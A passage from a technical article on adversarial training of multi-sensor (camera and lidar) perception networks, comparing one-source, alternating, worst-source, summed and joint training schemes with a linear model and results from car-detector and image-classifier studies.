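The tie also depends on equal budgets. If the lidar's budget is 10% larger than the camera's, the joint penalty becomes $(1+2a)+1.1\,(3-2a)=4.3-0.2a$, which is lowest at $a=1$. Joint training then puts all the shared weight on the camera, whose penalty rises to 3, although giving the camera about 55% of the shared weight would hold both penalties to 2.1. If the camera had the slightly larger budget, all the shared weight would go to the lidar. Budgets for real sensors are in different units, so there is no obvious way to set them equal.

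Joint training can even favour the wrong source, giving more of the shared weight to the one whose own weights are already larger. If the attacker's budget limits the Euclidean norm of the change to each source, instead of the largest change, the camera penalty is $\sqrt{\|\beta_1\|_2^2+\|g_1\|_2^2}$, and the lidar penalty has the same form. With the squared norms of 1, 2 and 4 from the noise example, worst-source training again gives the camera 62.5% of the shared weight, and both penalties are 1.60. Joint training gives the camera only 41%, which raises the lidar penalty to 1.84. It minimizes the sum of the two penalties, and adding shared weight to the lidar increases that sum by less because the lidar's own weights are larger.

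Alternating training does better than joint training in the original example. It minimises the average of $\ell(m-\epsilon p_1)$ and $\ell(m-\epsilon p_2)$. The logistic loss is strictly convex, so when the two penalties have a fixed sum, the average is lowest where they are equal. Alternating training therefore selects this even split, the best one, while joint training permits it without favouring it. With random noise and squared error this advantage disappears, because both methods minimise the same sum and choose the even split.

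### Defending one source at the expense of the other

Kim and Ghosh's formulas also cover one-source training, although they do not analyse it. If the trainer attacks only the camera, the loss depends on $p_1=\|\beta_1\|_1+\|g_1\|_1$ and not on $p_2$. With clean predictions held fixed, the loss is smallest when $g_1=0$ and $g_2=\beta_3$, so all the shared weight moves to the lidar.

| Training | Shared weight on the camera | Camera penalty | Lidar penalty |
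|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-source or alternating | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Joint | anything from 0% to 100% | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 |
| One-source, camera | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| One-source, lidar | 100% | 3 | 1 |

Compared with the balanced split, camera training lowers the camera penalty from 2 to 1 and raises the lidar penalty from 2 to 3. For a scene with a clean margin of 2.5 and a budget of $\epsilon=1$, the balanced model keeps a margin of 0.5 under an attack on either sensor, so it still classifies the scene correctly. After camera training, the margin is 1.5 under a camera attack and −0.5 under a lidar attack, so the lidar attack succeeds. This is negative cross-source transfer, in which training against attacks on one source makes the model less robust to attacks on the other.

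Clean accuracy does not change, and robustness to camera attacks improves. Someone who tested only these two things would see an improvement and no drawback.

The model also predicts that sources with more shared information should show more negative transfer, and sources with none should show no transfer, because camera training that starts from an even split moves half of $\|\beta_3\|_1$ to the lidar. The size of the training budget makes no difference in this model. Moving shared weight does not increase the error on clean data, so even a tiny budget is enough to move all of it, given enough training. Under random noise, the lidar error rises by more than the camera error falls. In the earlier noise example, going from an even split to no shared weight on the camera lowers the camera error from 2 to 1 but raises the lidar error from 3 to 6.

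Wang and colleagues measured negative transfer in their car detector, and the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) cites their finding as a reason to attack several sources during training. However, a shift of shared weight alone cannot explain the detector's large loss of clean accuracy.

### Clean accuracy and learned features

The linear example rules out any loss of clean accuracy by requiring $g_1+g_2=\beta_3$ and keeping $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ fixed. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is realistic when a linear regression has more parameters than training examples and the budget is below a certain threshold. Adversarial training then still fits the training data exactly, and it picks the solution with the smallest penalty among those that do. With a large enough budget, it sets every weight to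 zero, and the model gives the same output for every input. At budgets in between, one-source training on the camera could shrink $\beta_1$ as well as $g_1$. The braking model would then make less use of the colour of the brake light, which the lidar cannot replace.

Real sensors do not deliver identical copies of the shared information either. A lidar usually measures position more precisely than a camera, so moving weight from the lidar to the camera would reduce clean accuracy somewhat, and training on weak lidar attacks might move only part of the weight. Kim and Ghosh acknowledge that it is also hard to tell which parameters of a deep network carry shared information. In their detector experiments they therefore alternate clean and corrupted batches, which encourages good clean performance but does not guarantee it.

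The most important omission is probably that the features are fixed. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, analyse a late-fusion network whose branches learn their own features and whose last layer is linear. Let $M$ be the lead of the correct class over its closest rival on a clean input. The smallest change to source 1 that can overturn the decision satisfies

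$$\|\delta_1\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{M}{c_1\tau_1}.$$

$c_1$ measures how much weight the last layer gives to branch 1 when comparing the two classes, and $\tau_1$ limits how fast that branch's evidence for the correct class can change with its input. The bound for source 2 has the same numerator, so the source with the larger product $c\tau$ has the weaker guarantee. In the linear example $\tau$ is fixed, and the only way to protect the camera without losing clean accuracy is to reduce its weight. A network could instead learn camera features that change less under attack, which lowers $\tau_1$ without changing the lidar's weight. One-source training therefore risks negative transfer but need not cause it.

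Zhang and colleagues obtain a similar measure for networks by treating the loss as linear near a clean input. An attack on the features of source $m$ with budget $\epsilon_m$ then raises the loss by about $\epsilon_m\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|_F$, so the gradient norm replaces the weight norm. Unlike the weights of a linear model, the gradient varies with the input, so the camera may be the more vulnerable source in one scene and the lidar in another.

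## Attacking sources in turn, the worst one, or all at once

In the linear model, the choice of which source to attack during training determines how the shared weight is split among the sources. Nobody can work out that split by hand for a deep network, so the trainer has to choose a training scheme by its measured results and the computation it requires. With three sources, one update of worst-source training takes about three times the computation of one update of alternating or joint training.

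### Five training schemes

In every scheme, PGD computes perturbations of a fresh batch in $K$ steps, and a gradient step then updates the parameters. The schemes differ in which sources PGD perturbs and which losses the network learns from:

- One-source training: the trainer picks one source before training starts. PGD perturbs that source in every update, and the network learns from the resulting loss.
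- Alternating training: PGD perturbs source 1 in the first update, source 2 in the second and so on, and returns to source 1 after source $n$. A variant draws the source at random each time.
- Worst-source training: PGD attacks each source separately, starting from the clean batch every time. The trainer compares the $n$ losses and updates the network on the highest one only.
- Summed training: PGD runs the same $n$ separate attacks, and the network learns from the sum of all $n$ losses.
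- Joint training: PGD changes all sources in every step and keeps each one within its own budget. This gives a single perturbed batch and a single loss.

Alternating and summed training optimize nearly the same objective. If the learning rate is small, the parameters hardly change during one cycle through the sources, so the $n$ small steps of alternating training add up to roughly one step of summed training. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations* (2022) likewise treats averaging over attacks and picking one at random as two algorithms for the same problem.

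Worst-source training minimizes the highest loss rather than the sum. Suppose the loss is 2.0 under a camera attack and 0.5 under a lidar attack, and a possible update would lower the first by 0.3 and raise the second by 0.4. This update would lower the highest loss to 1.7, so it is an improvement under worst-source training, even though it would raise the sum from 2.5 to 2.6. As long as the camera loss stays higher, worst-source training is the same as one-source training on the camera. Lidar attacks affect training only once the lidar loss has caught up, which limits negative transfer.

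The trainer can pick the worst source once for the whole batch, as Kim and Ghosh do, or separately for each example. Tramèr and Boneh choose per example in a related problem, where the options are different kinds of change to one image. For a car detector, choosing per example would produce a batch in which some scenes have an altered image and others an altered scan.

### Clean batches between attacked ones

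Kim and Ghosh use clean data in every second update. These batches serve the same purpose as the constraint that kept clean predictions unchanged in the linear model.

The alternating algorithm, TRAINSSNALT, repeats a cycle of four updates for a camera and a lidar: a batch with camera noise, a clean batch, a batch with lidar noise and another clean batch. The worst-source algorithm, TRAINSSN, also uses a clean batch in every even-numbered update. In each odd-numbered update, it makes two copies of the batch, one with camera noise and one with lidar noise, and trains the network on the copy with the higher loss. In the experiments, which ran for 120,000 updates, the alternating algorithm added noise to each sensor in 30,000 of them. With three sources, it would add noise to each one only once every six updates.

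Yang and colleagues instead include clean data in every update. With three sources, their summed loss has four terms, one for the clean example and one for each single-source attack. The clean term therefore has a weight of one quarter, which would shrink with more sources. In Kim and Ghosh's algorithms, half the batches are clean regardless of the number of sources.

Including clean examples in training rewards features that are useful on clean data but useless under attack, which training only on attacked inputs does not do. Clean examples add little compute because they need no PGD steps. They would be partly redundant if the attack were exact, because the attacker may always leave the input unchanged, so the clean loss can never exceed the loss under the strongest attack.

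### Counting passes through the network

Each backward pass in PGD runs through the whole network to the inputs, so it gives gradients for every source at once. A joint attack therefore needs no more passes than an attack on one source. Both take $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes, plus one more of each for the parameter update.

Worst-source training takes $nK$ forward and $nK$ backward passes for its separate attacks. It then takes $n$ forward passes to compare the final losses, and one forward and one backward pass for the update. After the attacks, summed training takes $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes to compute the gradient of all $n$ losses. The table gives the counts for $n = 3$ sources and $K = 10$ PGD steps.

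| Scheme | Forward passes | Backward passes | $n=3$, $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-source, alternating or joint | $K+1$ | $K+1$ | 11 and 11 |
| Worst-source | $nK+n+1$ | $nK+1$ | 34 and 31 |
| Summed | $nK+n$ | $nK+n$ | 33 and 33 |
| Summed, with a clean term | $nK+n+1$ | $nK+n+1$ | 34 and 34 |

A trainer can skip the three comparison passes of worst-source training by using the loss from PGD's last step to rank the sources. That leaves 31 forward and 31 backward passes, which is only a small reduction because the attacks account for 30 of each.

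The algorithms differ less in computation in Kim and Ghosh's experiments, because random noise needs no PGD steps. Their worst-source algorithm takes $n+1$ forward passes and one backward pass per noisy update, while the alternating algorithm takes one of each. They considered running $n$ backward passes and keeping only the gradient of the highest loss, but this would have required storing $n$ sets of gradients.

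In a late-fusion network, separate attacks can take much less computation than the table shows. While PGD changes the camera image, the lidar features stay the same, so the trainer can compute them once and store them. Suppose the network has three branches of equal size and a fusion part one tenth the size of a branch. Each step of a single-source attack then takes 1.1 branch passes, and each step of a joint attack takes 3.1. Ten steps against each of the three sources take 33 branch passes in total, close to the 31 for ten steps of a joint attack. Alternating training still takes the fewest, at 11. These savings disappear with early fusion, because the first layer mixes the sources.

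### Random noise on a car detector

Kim and Ghosh compared three schemes on AVOD, the detector that locates cars in three dimensions. They used KITTI, a collection of road scenes recorded from a moving car, with 3,712 scenes for training and 3,769 for testing. Their version of joint training added random noise to both sensors at once. They did not use adversarial noise, which is chosen to mislead the network, in either training or testing.

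In the first set of experiments, the detector used mean fusion, which averages the camera and lidar features element by element. The table gives average precision in percent for KITTI's easy and moderate difficulty levels. minAP is the lower of the two scores measured with noise on only the camera or only the lidar.

| Training | Clean, easy | Clean, moderate | minAP, easy | minAP, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
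| Clean data only | 76.4 | 72.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| Noise on both sensors | 76.0 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 52.7 |
| Worst-source | 76.3 | 67.1 | 71.7 | 62.1 |
| Alternating | 77.5 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 57.6 |

At the easy level, both single-source schemes scored about ten points higher than training with noise on both sensors at once. Worst-source training was no better than alternating training at that level, but scored 4.5 points higher at the moderate level and 0.9 higher at the hard level. When Kim and Ghosh scored the boxes as seen from above, which ignores height, the three schemes performed similarly. At the easy level they scored between 87.7% and 89.4%, compared with 65.6% for the detector trained on clean data.

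The linear model doesn't predict the large advantage of alternating training over training with noise on both sensors. Under random noise, both schemes should produce the same even split. The strength of the noise may explain the difference. The camera noise had a standard deviation of three quarters of the full colour range, so a training scene with noise on both sensors contained no intact source, and the detector had little chance to learn to rely on one. Even when tested with noise on both sensors, this detector scored 61.3% at the easy level, compared with 69.3% for worst-source training and 71.6% for alternating training. Kim and Ghosh attribute this to corrupted features combined with the limitations of mean fusion.

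Performance on clean scenes fell by five to six points at the moderate level under all three schemes, even though training included clean batches, but by at most one point at the other two levels. Robust training may not fully explain the drop, since an undefended detector with a different fusion layer also scored only 67.7% on clean scenes at the moderate level.

The ranking depended on the fusion layer and the type of corruption. Kim and Ghosh's latent ensemble layer learns how much each camera and lidar channel should contribute to each output channel, with a penalty for using many of them. They also tested downsampling, which keeps 16 of the lidar's 64 lasers and blacks out three of every four lines of the image. The next table gives minAP at the easy level.

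| Fusion layer and corruption | Clean data only | Both sensors corrupted | Worst-source | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fusion, noise | 47.4 | 61.5 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| Latent ensemble layer, noise | 62.0 | 74.2 | 68.2 | 68.6 |
| Latent ensemble layer, downsampling | 61.7 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 64.8 |

With the latent ensemble layer, training with both sensors corrupted gave the best result under noise. Under downsampling, alternating training scored 8.5 points below worst-source training and only three points above no defence. The ranking also varied with the fusion method when Kim and Ghosh retrained only the layers after the branches. Alternating training came first with mean fusion, at 70.1%, and last with feature concatenation, at 44.3%.

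Worst-source training has the most consistent record in these tests. At the moderate level, it beat the runner-up by 2.1 to 4.5 points in all three settings in the table. Kim and Ghosh suggest that alternating training may be good enough when there are only two sources. They repeated each noise test five times, but this measures only variation from the test noise. The results seem to come from one training run per scheme, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

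### The same schemes under real attacks

Yang and colleagues adapted the alternating scheme and the latent ensemble layer to adversarial attacks, as a baseline for their own defence. Recognition of kitchen actions under attack rose from 0.0% to between 6.6% and 12.0%, depending on the attacked source, and was 30.5% on clean videos. For cars in street scenes, the baseline did worse than an undefended network. Its average precision was 71.4% on clean data, compared with 93.5% for the undefended network, and 4.0% under an attack on the colour image, compared with 14.3%. In Kim and Ghosh's tests, AVOD with the same scheme and fusion layer had kept about 90% of its clean score on easy scenes under single-sensor noise, so success against noise does not reliably predict success against attacks.

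Another baseline also learned from clean data and single-source attacks, but used a gate that weights each source's features according to the input. Its average precision for cars was 57.2% under an attack on the colour image and at least 41.6% under the other attacks. The fusion layer can thus matter at least as much as the choice of attacked source.

Yang and colleagues' own method, which uses summed training, did better still, with 85.1% under the attack on the colour image. But it also has a different fusion layer and an additional network that learns to identify the attacked source. They did not train the same network with alternating, worst-source and summed losses, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from summed training. There is therefore little direct evidence on how the three schemes compare under real attacks on different sources.

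### Several kinds of attack on one image

Researchers have compared the schemes much more closely for the related problem of making an image classifier robust to several types of perturbation. The usual types differ in which norm of the perturbation the budget limits. An attacker alters all pixels slightly under an $\ell_\infty$ budget (largest change) and can alter a few pixels strongly under an $\ell_1$ budget (sum of absolute changes). An $\ell_2$ budget (Euclidean norm) lies between the two.

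Tramèr and Boneh trained classifiers with a "max" and an "avg" strategy, which correspond to worst-source and summed training. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, the max strategy classified 61.1% of images correctly under both attacks, and the avg strategy 59.4%. A classifier trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only against $\ell_1$ attacks reached 66.2%, so the ideal score for a single classifier facing both was 66.2%. Both strategies reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the remaining errors came from a failure to generalise to new images.

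Maini and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the maximum scored 42.1% against all three attack types and the average scored 34.9%. On CIFAR-10, the maximum scored 34.9% and the average 40.6%. Both methods were hard to tune. On MNIST, only a tenth of the settings tried for the maximum gave more than 40%.

Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), computes one candidate move for each type at every PGD step and continues from the candidate with the highest loss. This raised the scores to 58.4% on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR-10. About 40% of the settings gave more than 50% on MNIST.

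In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) trained the same small network with each method on CIFAR-10. "All three" in the table is the share of images the network classified correctly under every type of attack. The training times come from shorter runs with the same architecture.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | All three | Time per epoch |
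|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 s |
| One type at random per batch | 83.9% | 40.7% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 s |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 s |
| Maximum | 80.4% | 45.7% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 s |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 s |

Random choice matched the average in a third of the time, as expected if the two optimize the same objective. The maximum gained about four points against all three attacks together and lost about as much clean accuracy. The gain came from making accuracy more even across the attacks. Compared with random choice, accuracy rose by five points under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and fell by more than five under $\ell_1$ attacks. The measured times agree well with the pass counts. MSD's time falls in between because it computes one gradient for all the candidate moves and repeats only the forward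 pass for each.

The maximum beat the average here on the same dataset and type of network for which Maini and colleagues had found the opposite. It also won all three comparisons in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, by Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), who introduced the random scheme. On CIFAR-10, the scores against all attacks were 39.7% for the maximum, 34.1% for the average and 35.0% for random choice. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) also found that a min-max strategy did slightly better than averaging. Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result is therefore the exception, possibly because of how they tuned the maximum.

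Choosing attacks at random saves training time that can be used for other improvements. Madaan and colleagues added a loss term that penalises the network for giving different outputs for the clean image, the attacked image and a copy with random noise. This raised the score against all attacks from 35.0% to 40.6% and the training time from 5.5 to 6.8 hours. Training a second network to generate more useful noise raised the score to 41.4% and the time to 8.4 hours. Training against the worst attack took 16.3 hours and scored 39.7%. The extra loss term lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 80.3% without the noise network and 81.7% with it.

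Croce and Hein's own method also uses only one type of attack per batch. It leaves out $\ell_2$ attacks, because a linear classifier that withstands $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of the usual sizes also withstands the usual $\ell_2$ attack. A network trained from scratch with this method scored 42.4% against all three types, two points more than one trained with a type chosen at random from all three. For a network that already withstood $\ell_\infty$ attacks, three epochs of training with any of the methods raised the score against all three types from 7.7% to between 40.6% and 42.6%.

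Newer papers still use these schemes as baselines. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and correctly classifies 39.7% of images from a hundred-class subset of ImageNet under all three types of attack, versus 35.8% for MSD. On CIFAR-100 the scores are 18.2% and 15.2%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to an existing multi-attack method and improves its score against all three types on CIFAR-10. *Generalist++* (2025) also compares its method with averaging and MSD, but its "union" score is the average of the accuracies under two attacks, which can hide a weakness to one of them.

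### What carries over to sources

The trade-off between computation and worst-case performance should carry over from perturbation types to sources, because it follows from how the schemes work. In both cases, alternating training approximates summed training with about $1/n$ of the computation, and only training on the maximum loss concentrates on the weakest point. The size of the gain is less certain, because perturbation types all act on the same pixels, while an attack on one source leaves the other sources intact.

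This difference affects what a network can achieve. Tramèr and Boneh analyse a simple task from Tsipras and colleagues. In this task, one strong feature usually indicates the right class, and many weak features are useful only together. An $\ell_1$ attack can reverse the strong feature, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack can reverse all the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can be right more than half the time on average over the two attacks.

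Suppose a camera and a lidar each show without error whether there is a car, and an attacker can completely overwrite either one, but not both. If the camera shows a car and the lidar does not, either there is a car and the attacker overwrote the lidar, or the road is empty and the attacker overwrote the camera. Any fixed answer is wrong in one of these cases, so no training scheme can raise the average accuracy over the two attacks above 50%. Adding a third sensor removes the problem, because a majority vote is then always right. The problem also disappears if the attacker's budget is too small to overwrite a source.

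MSD does not carry over well because it relies on overlap between the permitted sets for different perturbation types, which keeps a perturbation made under one type partly usable under another. In the plot of camera and lidar changes, the single-source attacks form a cross whose arms meet only at the clean input. Switching from the lidar to the camera halfway through an attack would mean undoing every change to the lidar scan. Tramèr and Boneh expected that efficient attacks on a union of sets would be hard to find when the sets barely overlap.

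A faster approximation might still be possible. One backward pass on the clean input gives the gradients for all sources, and the trainer can use them to estimate how much an attack on each source would raise the loss, much as Zhang and colleagues do. Running PGD only on the source with the highest estimate would take about $K+2$ passes instead of $nK$ or more. However, the estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear, so the source with the highest estimate may not be the worst after ten steps.

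Worst-source training also depends on the attacks being equally effective at finding each source's weaknesses. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh's classifiers learned to mask their gradients, which made gradient-based $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks largely ineffective, but attacks that do not use gradients still succeeded. If a car detector learned to mask its lidar gradients, the lidar loss under PGD would be low and worst-source training would keep attacking the camera. A badly chosen step size for the lidar attack would have the same effect. Alternating training would still attack the lidar, although masked gradients would weaken those attacks too.

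Croce and Hein's rule for choosing the next attack could combine the low cost of alternating training with some of the focus of worst-source training. They keep a running average of the error rate under each attack and draw the next attack with a probability proportional to it. For sources, the probability of attacking source $i$ would be

$$p_i=\frac{e_i}{e_1+\dots+e_n},$$

where $e_i$ is the recent error rate on training batches with source $i$ attacked. With error rates of 60% for the camera and 30% for the lidar, two thirds of the attacks would go to the camera. The rule needs no additional passes, because every attacked batch supplies its own error rate. In Croce and Hein's experiments it was mainly useful for short runs that started from a network already robust to one type of attack. After one epoch on ImageNet, their method scored about two points higher against all three types than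 random choice, though part of that gain may come from leaving out the $\ell_2$ attacks.

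## Whether robustness to attacks on one source carries over to another

Training against attacks on one source takes less computation than attacking each source separately. But when sources share information, the linear model predicts that this training makes the network more vulnerable to attacks on the others, because shared weight moves away from the attacked source. Experiments on a car detector and on networks that recognise human actions mostly agree with this prediction. Training the car detector against camera attacks also often left it more vulnerable to camera attacks, which the linear model does not predict.

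### Three effects of one-source training

Let $C(\theta)$ be a network's score on clean data and $A_j(\theta)$ its score under an attack on source $j$. Write $\theta_0$ for the parameters after ordinary training and $\theta_i$ for the parameters after one-source training on source $i$. One-source training then has three effects:

- on attacks on the same source: $A_i(\theta_i)-A_i(\theta_0)$
- on attacks on another source $j$, which is the cross-source transfer: $A_j(\theta_i)-A_j(\theta_0)$
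- on clean data: $C(\theta_i)-C(\theta_0)$

In the linear model the first is positive, the second negative and the third zero.

In a real network, lost clean accuracy also lowers the scores under attack. Suppose an ordinary detector scores 0.36 on clean scenes and 0.34 under a lidar attack, and after camera training it scores 0.20 and 0.19. The transfer is −0.15, but the lidar attack removes about 5% of the clean score in both cases, so the detector has become worse at finding cars without becoming more sensitive to the lidar attack. The ratio $A_j/C$, the share of the clean score that survives the attack, distinguishes a loss of lidar robustness from a loss of clean accuracy.

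A strong test attack can also hide negative transfer. If the attack already brings the ordinary network's score close to zero, the adversarially trained network's score cannot be much lower.

### A car detector trained on one sensor and attacked on the other

Wang and colleagues measured all three effects on the early-fusion and late-fusion forms of the YOLOv4 car detector. They trained six versions of each, using attacks that altered the camera image, the lidar scan or both, either across the whole input or only inside the bounding boxes of cars. Each training attack took a single gradient step, with a limit of 2 intensity levels for pixels and 0.3 metres for laser points. They then tested the detectors with PGD attacks on one sensor at a time, using 118 scenes from KITTI and 202 from Waymo, another collection of road scenes.

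Before any adversarial training, attacks on the camera did much more damage than attacks on the lidar. *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception* (Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik, 2020), an earlier study from the same group, had found the same with small classifiers that decide whether there is a car ahead. Shifting the laser points on the car never changed a fused classifier's decision, although a lidar-only classifier was easy to fool.

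Training on image attacks made a camera-only detector more robust to image attacks, at least up to a test budget of 5 intensity levels, but it often made the fused detectors less robust to them. Training on lidar attacks clearly helped the early-fusion detector against attacks on the whole scan. However, the ordinary detector was already quite robust to attacks on the points inside car boxes, and every adversarially trained version did worse against them.

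Training against attacks on one source generally made the detector less robust to attacks on the other. Training on whole-image attacks sharply lowered robustness to both kinds of lidar attack, though early fusion generally held up better than late fusion. Training on image attacks inside car boxes did less harm, but the loss was still noticeable. Lidar training usually made the detector more vulnerable to image attacks, but the losses were smaller. The exception was the late-fusion detector trained on lidar attacks inside car boxes, which was as robust to image attacks as the ordinary one.

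The asymmetry has a simple explanation in the linear model. If ordinary training puts 90% of the shared weight on the camera, training against camera attacks can move all of that 90% to the unprotected lidar, while training against lidar attacks can move only the remaining 10%. Lidar attacks were harmless to the ordinary detectors, which suggests that those detectors also relied mostly on the camera.

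Lower clean accuracy also explains part of the harm. On Waymo, the ordinary early-fusion detector's score under attacks on the laser points inside car boxes stayed fairly close to its clean score of 0.361. After whole-image training, the detector scored only 0.200 without any attack, so it could not match the ordinary detector under these attacks, however little it relied on the lidar. Lidar training reduced clean accuracy less. Early fusion's clean score fell to 0.301 after training against attacks on the whole scan and to 0.338 after training against attacks inside car boxes, while late fusion's fell from 0.350 to 0.295 and 0.331, respectively.

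### Joint training of the detector

Training on both sensors at once helped a little. The early-fusion detector became more robust than the ordinary one to attacks on the whole image and on the whole scan, though Wang and colleagues concede that the improvement was not striking. The late-fusion detector was still worse than the ordinary one under image attacks. Both detectors became more robust to attacks on the whole scan but less robust to lidar attacks inside car boxes.

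The table gives mAP on clean KITTI scenes. In each pair, the first number is for training with attacks on the whole input, and the second is for training with attacks only inside car boxes. The last row is for AVOD, the three-dimensional detector from Kim and Ghosh's experiments, and covers only cars.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Lidar attacks | Image attacks | Attacks on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
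| Camera only | 0.441 | – | 0.346 / 0.380 | – |
| Lidar only | 0.323 | 0.259 / 0.274 | – | – |
| Early fusion | 0.478 | 0.398 / 0.412 | 0.411 / 0.441 | 0.424 / 0.446 |
| Late fusion | 0.450 | 0.403 / 0.417 | 0.403 / 0.422 | 0.405 / 0.428 |
| AVOD | 0.744 | 0.653 / 0.699 | 0.685 / 0.709 | 0.672 / 0.713 |

Joint training reduced the YOLOv4 detectors' clean accuracy no more than training on one sensor did, so there is little reason to leave out the second sensor.

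Whole-image training cut the early-fusion detector's clean score by 14% on KITTI, compared with 45% on Waymo. For KITTI, Wang and colleagues started the YOLOv4 networks from weights trained on Waymo, which may have reduced the loss. The robustness results were much the same on both datasets, though the early-fusion detector was even less sensitive to lidar attacks on KITTI, apparently because it used the lidar even less.

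### Whole-image attacks and attacks inside car boxes

The perturbation budget limits how much each pixel may change, but not how many pixels may change. If $M$ is the set of pixels open to the attacker, a small attack raises the loss by about

$$\epsilon_c\sum_{p\in M}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{c,p}}\right|.$$

If car boxes cover a twentieth of the image and the gradient is equally large everywhere, an attack on the whole image is twenty times as strong as one inside the boxes with the same budget. Gradients are probably larger near the cars, so the real ratio should be lower.

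Training on attacks inside the boxes gave a higher clean score than training on attacks across the whole input in all eleven pairs in the table, and less negative transfer. With joint training, it also almost always produced more robust detectors, even when the test attack covered the whole image or scan. This is surprising because every perturbation inside the boxes is also a permitted perturbation of the whole image. A detector that had learned to withstand whole-image attacks would therefore withstand attacks inside the boxes, but the reverse is not guaranteed.

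Wang and colleagues explain this as overfitting to an unrealistic attacker. In their example, a late-fusion detector draws a huge box around a car after whole-image training. The box contains the car, so it is safe in a sense, but the vehicle can no longer use it to locate the obstacle's edges. It also counts as an error, because benchmarks usually require an overlap of at least 50%. If the true box measures 100 by 50 pixels and the predicted box around it measures 200 by 100, they share 5,000 of a combined 20,000 pixels, an overlap of 25%.

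Whole-image attacks seem more likely to have been too hard to learn from than to have caused overfitting. A network that overfits to its training attack should at least do well against that attack, and the fused detectors often did badly against image attacks of every kind. In the earlier classifier study, moving only the background points fooled the lidar classifier almost as often as moving all the points, so the classifier evidently relied on the surroundings, perhaps on the gap in the scan where a car would otherwise be. Attacks on the whole input may be harder to learn from because they corrupt this context in every training scene, while attacks inside car boxes leave it intact.

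Whole-image attacks can be realistic. Stickers on a car leave the sky behind it unchanged, but an attacker who interferes with the camera itself can distort the whole image. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an extra lens in front of the camera, as well as motion blur of the kind that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. These attacks are still far more constrained than setting every pixel separately, so neither of Wang and colleagues' two training attacks matches them well.

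### Why camera training failed to protect the camera

Greater reliance on the lidar would explain the negative transfer but not the failure against image attacks, since a detector that relies less on its camera should be less affected by attacks on it.

The clean scores support the same conclusion. At the extreme, training on image attacks would make the detector ignore the camera. It would then perform like the lidar-only detector, which scored 0.238 on clean Waymo scenes, and image attacks would have no effect on it. After training on whole-image attacks, the early-fusion detector scored 0.200 on Waymo, worse than if it had ignored the image. On KITTI it scored 0.411, against 0.323 for the lidar-only detector, so it still made good use of the camera there. After training on whole-scan attacks, the early-fusion detector scored below the camera-only detector on both datasets, at 0.301 against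 0.322 on Waymo and 0.398 against 0.441 on KITTI. Something besides a change in how much the detector relied on each sensor must have gone wrong.

Catastrophic overfitting, which single-step training can cause, seems an unlikely explanation. It typically leaves clean accuracy high or even raises it, but here clean accuracy nearly halved. The camera-only detector also gained robustness to image attacks. A milder mismatch between the training attack and PGD is still possible, and testing the fused detectors with the single-step attack as well would show how large it is.

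Wang and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, computing image perturbations on the camera-only detector and applying them to the fused detectors. Adversarial training on images clearly improved performance against these perturbations. The fused detectors had therefore learned some robustness to altered images, but it disappeared once the attacker could tailor the perturbation to the network. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the transferred perturbations for the trained detectors came from a camera-only detector that was also adversarially trained. When Wang and colleagues used transferred perturbations for training, performance on clean scenes suffered badly.

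The training schedule lasted 25 epochs, compared with 300 for ordinary training. The learning rate rose for the first 40% of training and then fell. Wang and colleagues also tried a conventional schedule that ran until the loss stopped improving, which took much longer and did not make the detectors more robust. This makes it less likely that the short schedule limited robustness, at least for YOLOv4.

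AVOD, which Wang and colleagues trained with a conventional schedule, behaved differently. Training against attacks on either sensor slightly raised robustness to those attacks and lowered robustness to attacks on the other sensor, as the linear model predicts. Joint training left AVOD about as robust to lidar attacks as lidar training did, and far more robust to image attacks. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that training on a sensor can make that sensor robust therefore fits AVOD, but not the YOLOv4 detectors trained on image attacks.

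It is hard to say which difference between the detectors matters. AVOD views the lidar scan from above, which preserves small shifts of the laser points that the depth maps for YOLOv4 partly smooth out. That made AVOD more vulnerable to lidar attacks than to image attacks, so Wang and colleagues halved its lidar budget in training to 0.15 metres. Adversarial training can still work for detectors of this type. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a significant gain for three-dimensional detectors from adversarial training combined with a step that removes noise from the features.

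Small test sets add uncertainty, but they can't explain the main results. A proportion of 0.36 measured on 202 scenes has a standard error of about 0.03. An mAP is more complicated than a proportion, but a fall from 0.361 to 0.200 is clearly too large to be chance. The gap of 0.013 between joint and image training in the KITTI table could be chance, and so could the exception for late fusion, since it rests on one of many comparisons.

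### Video and skeletons

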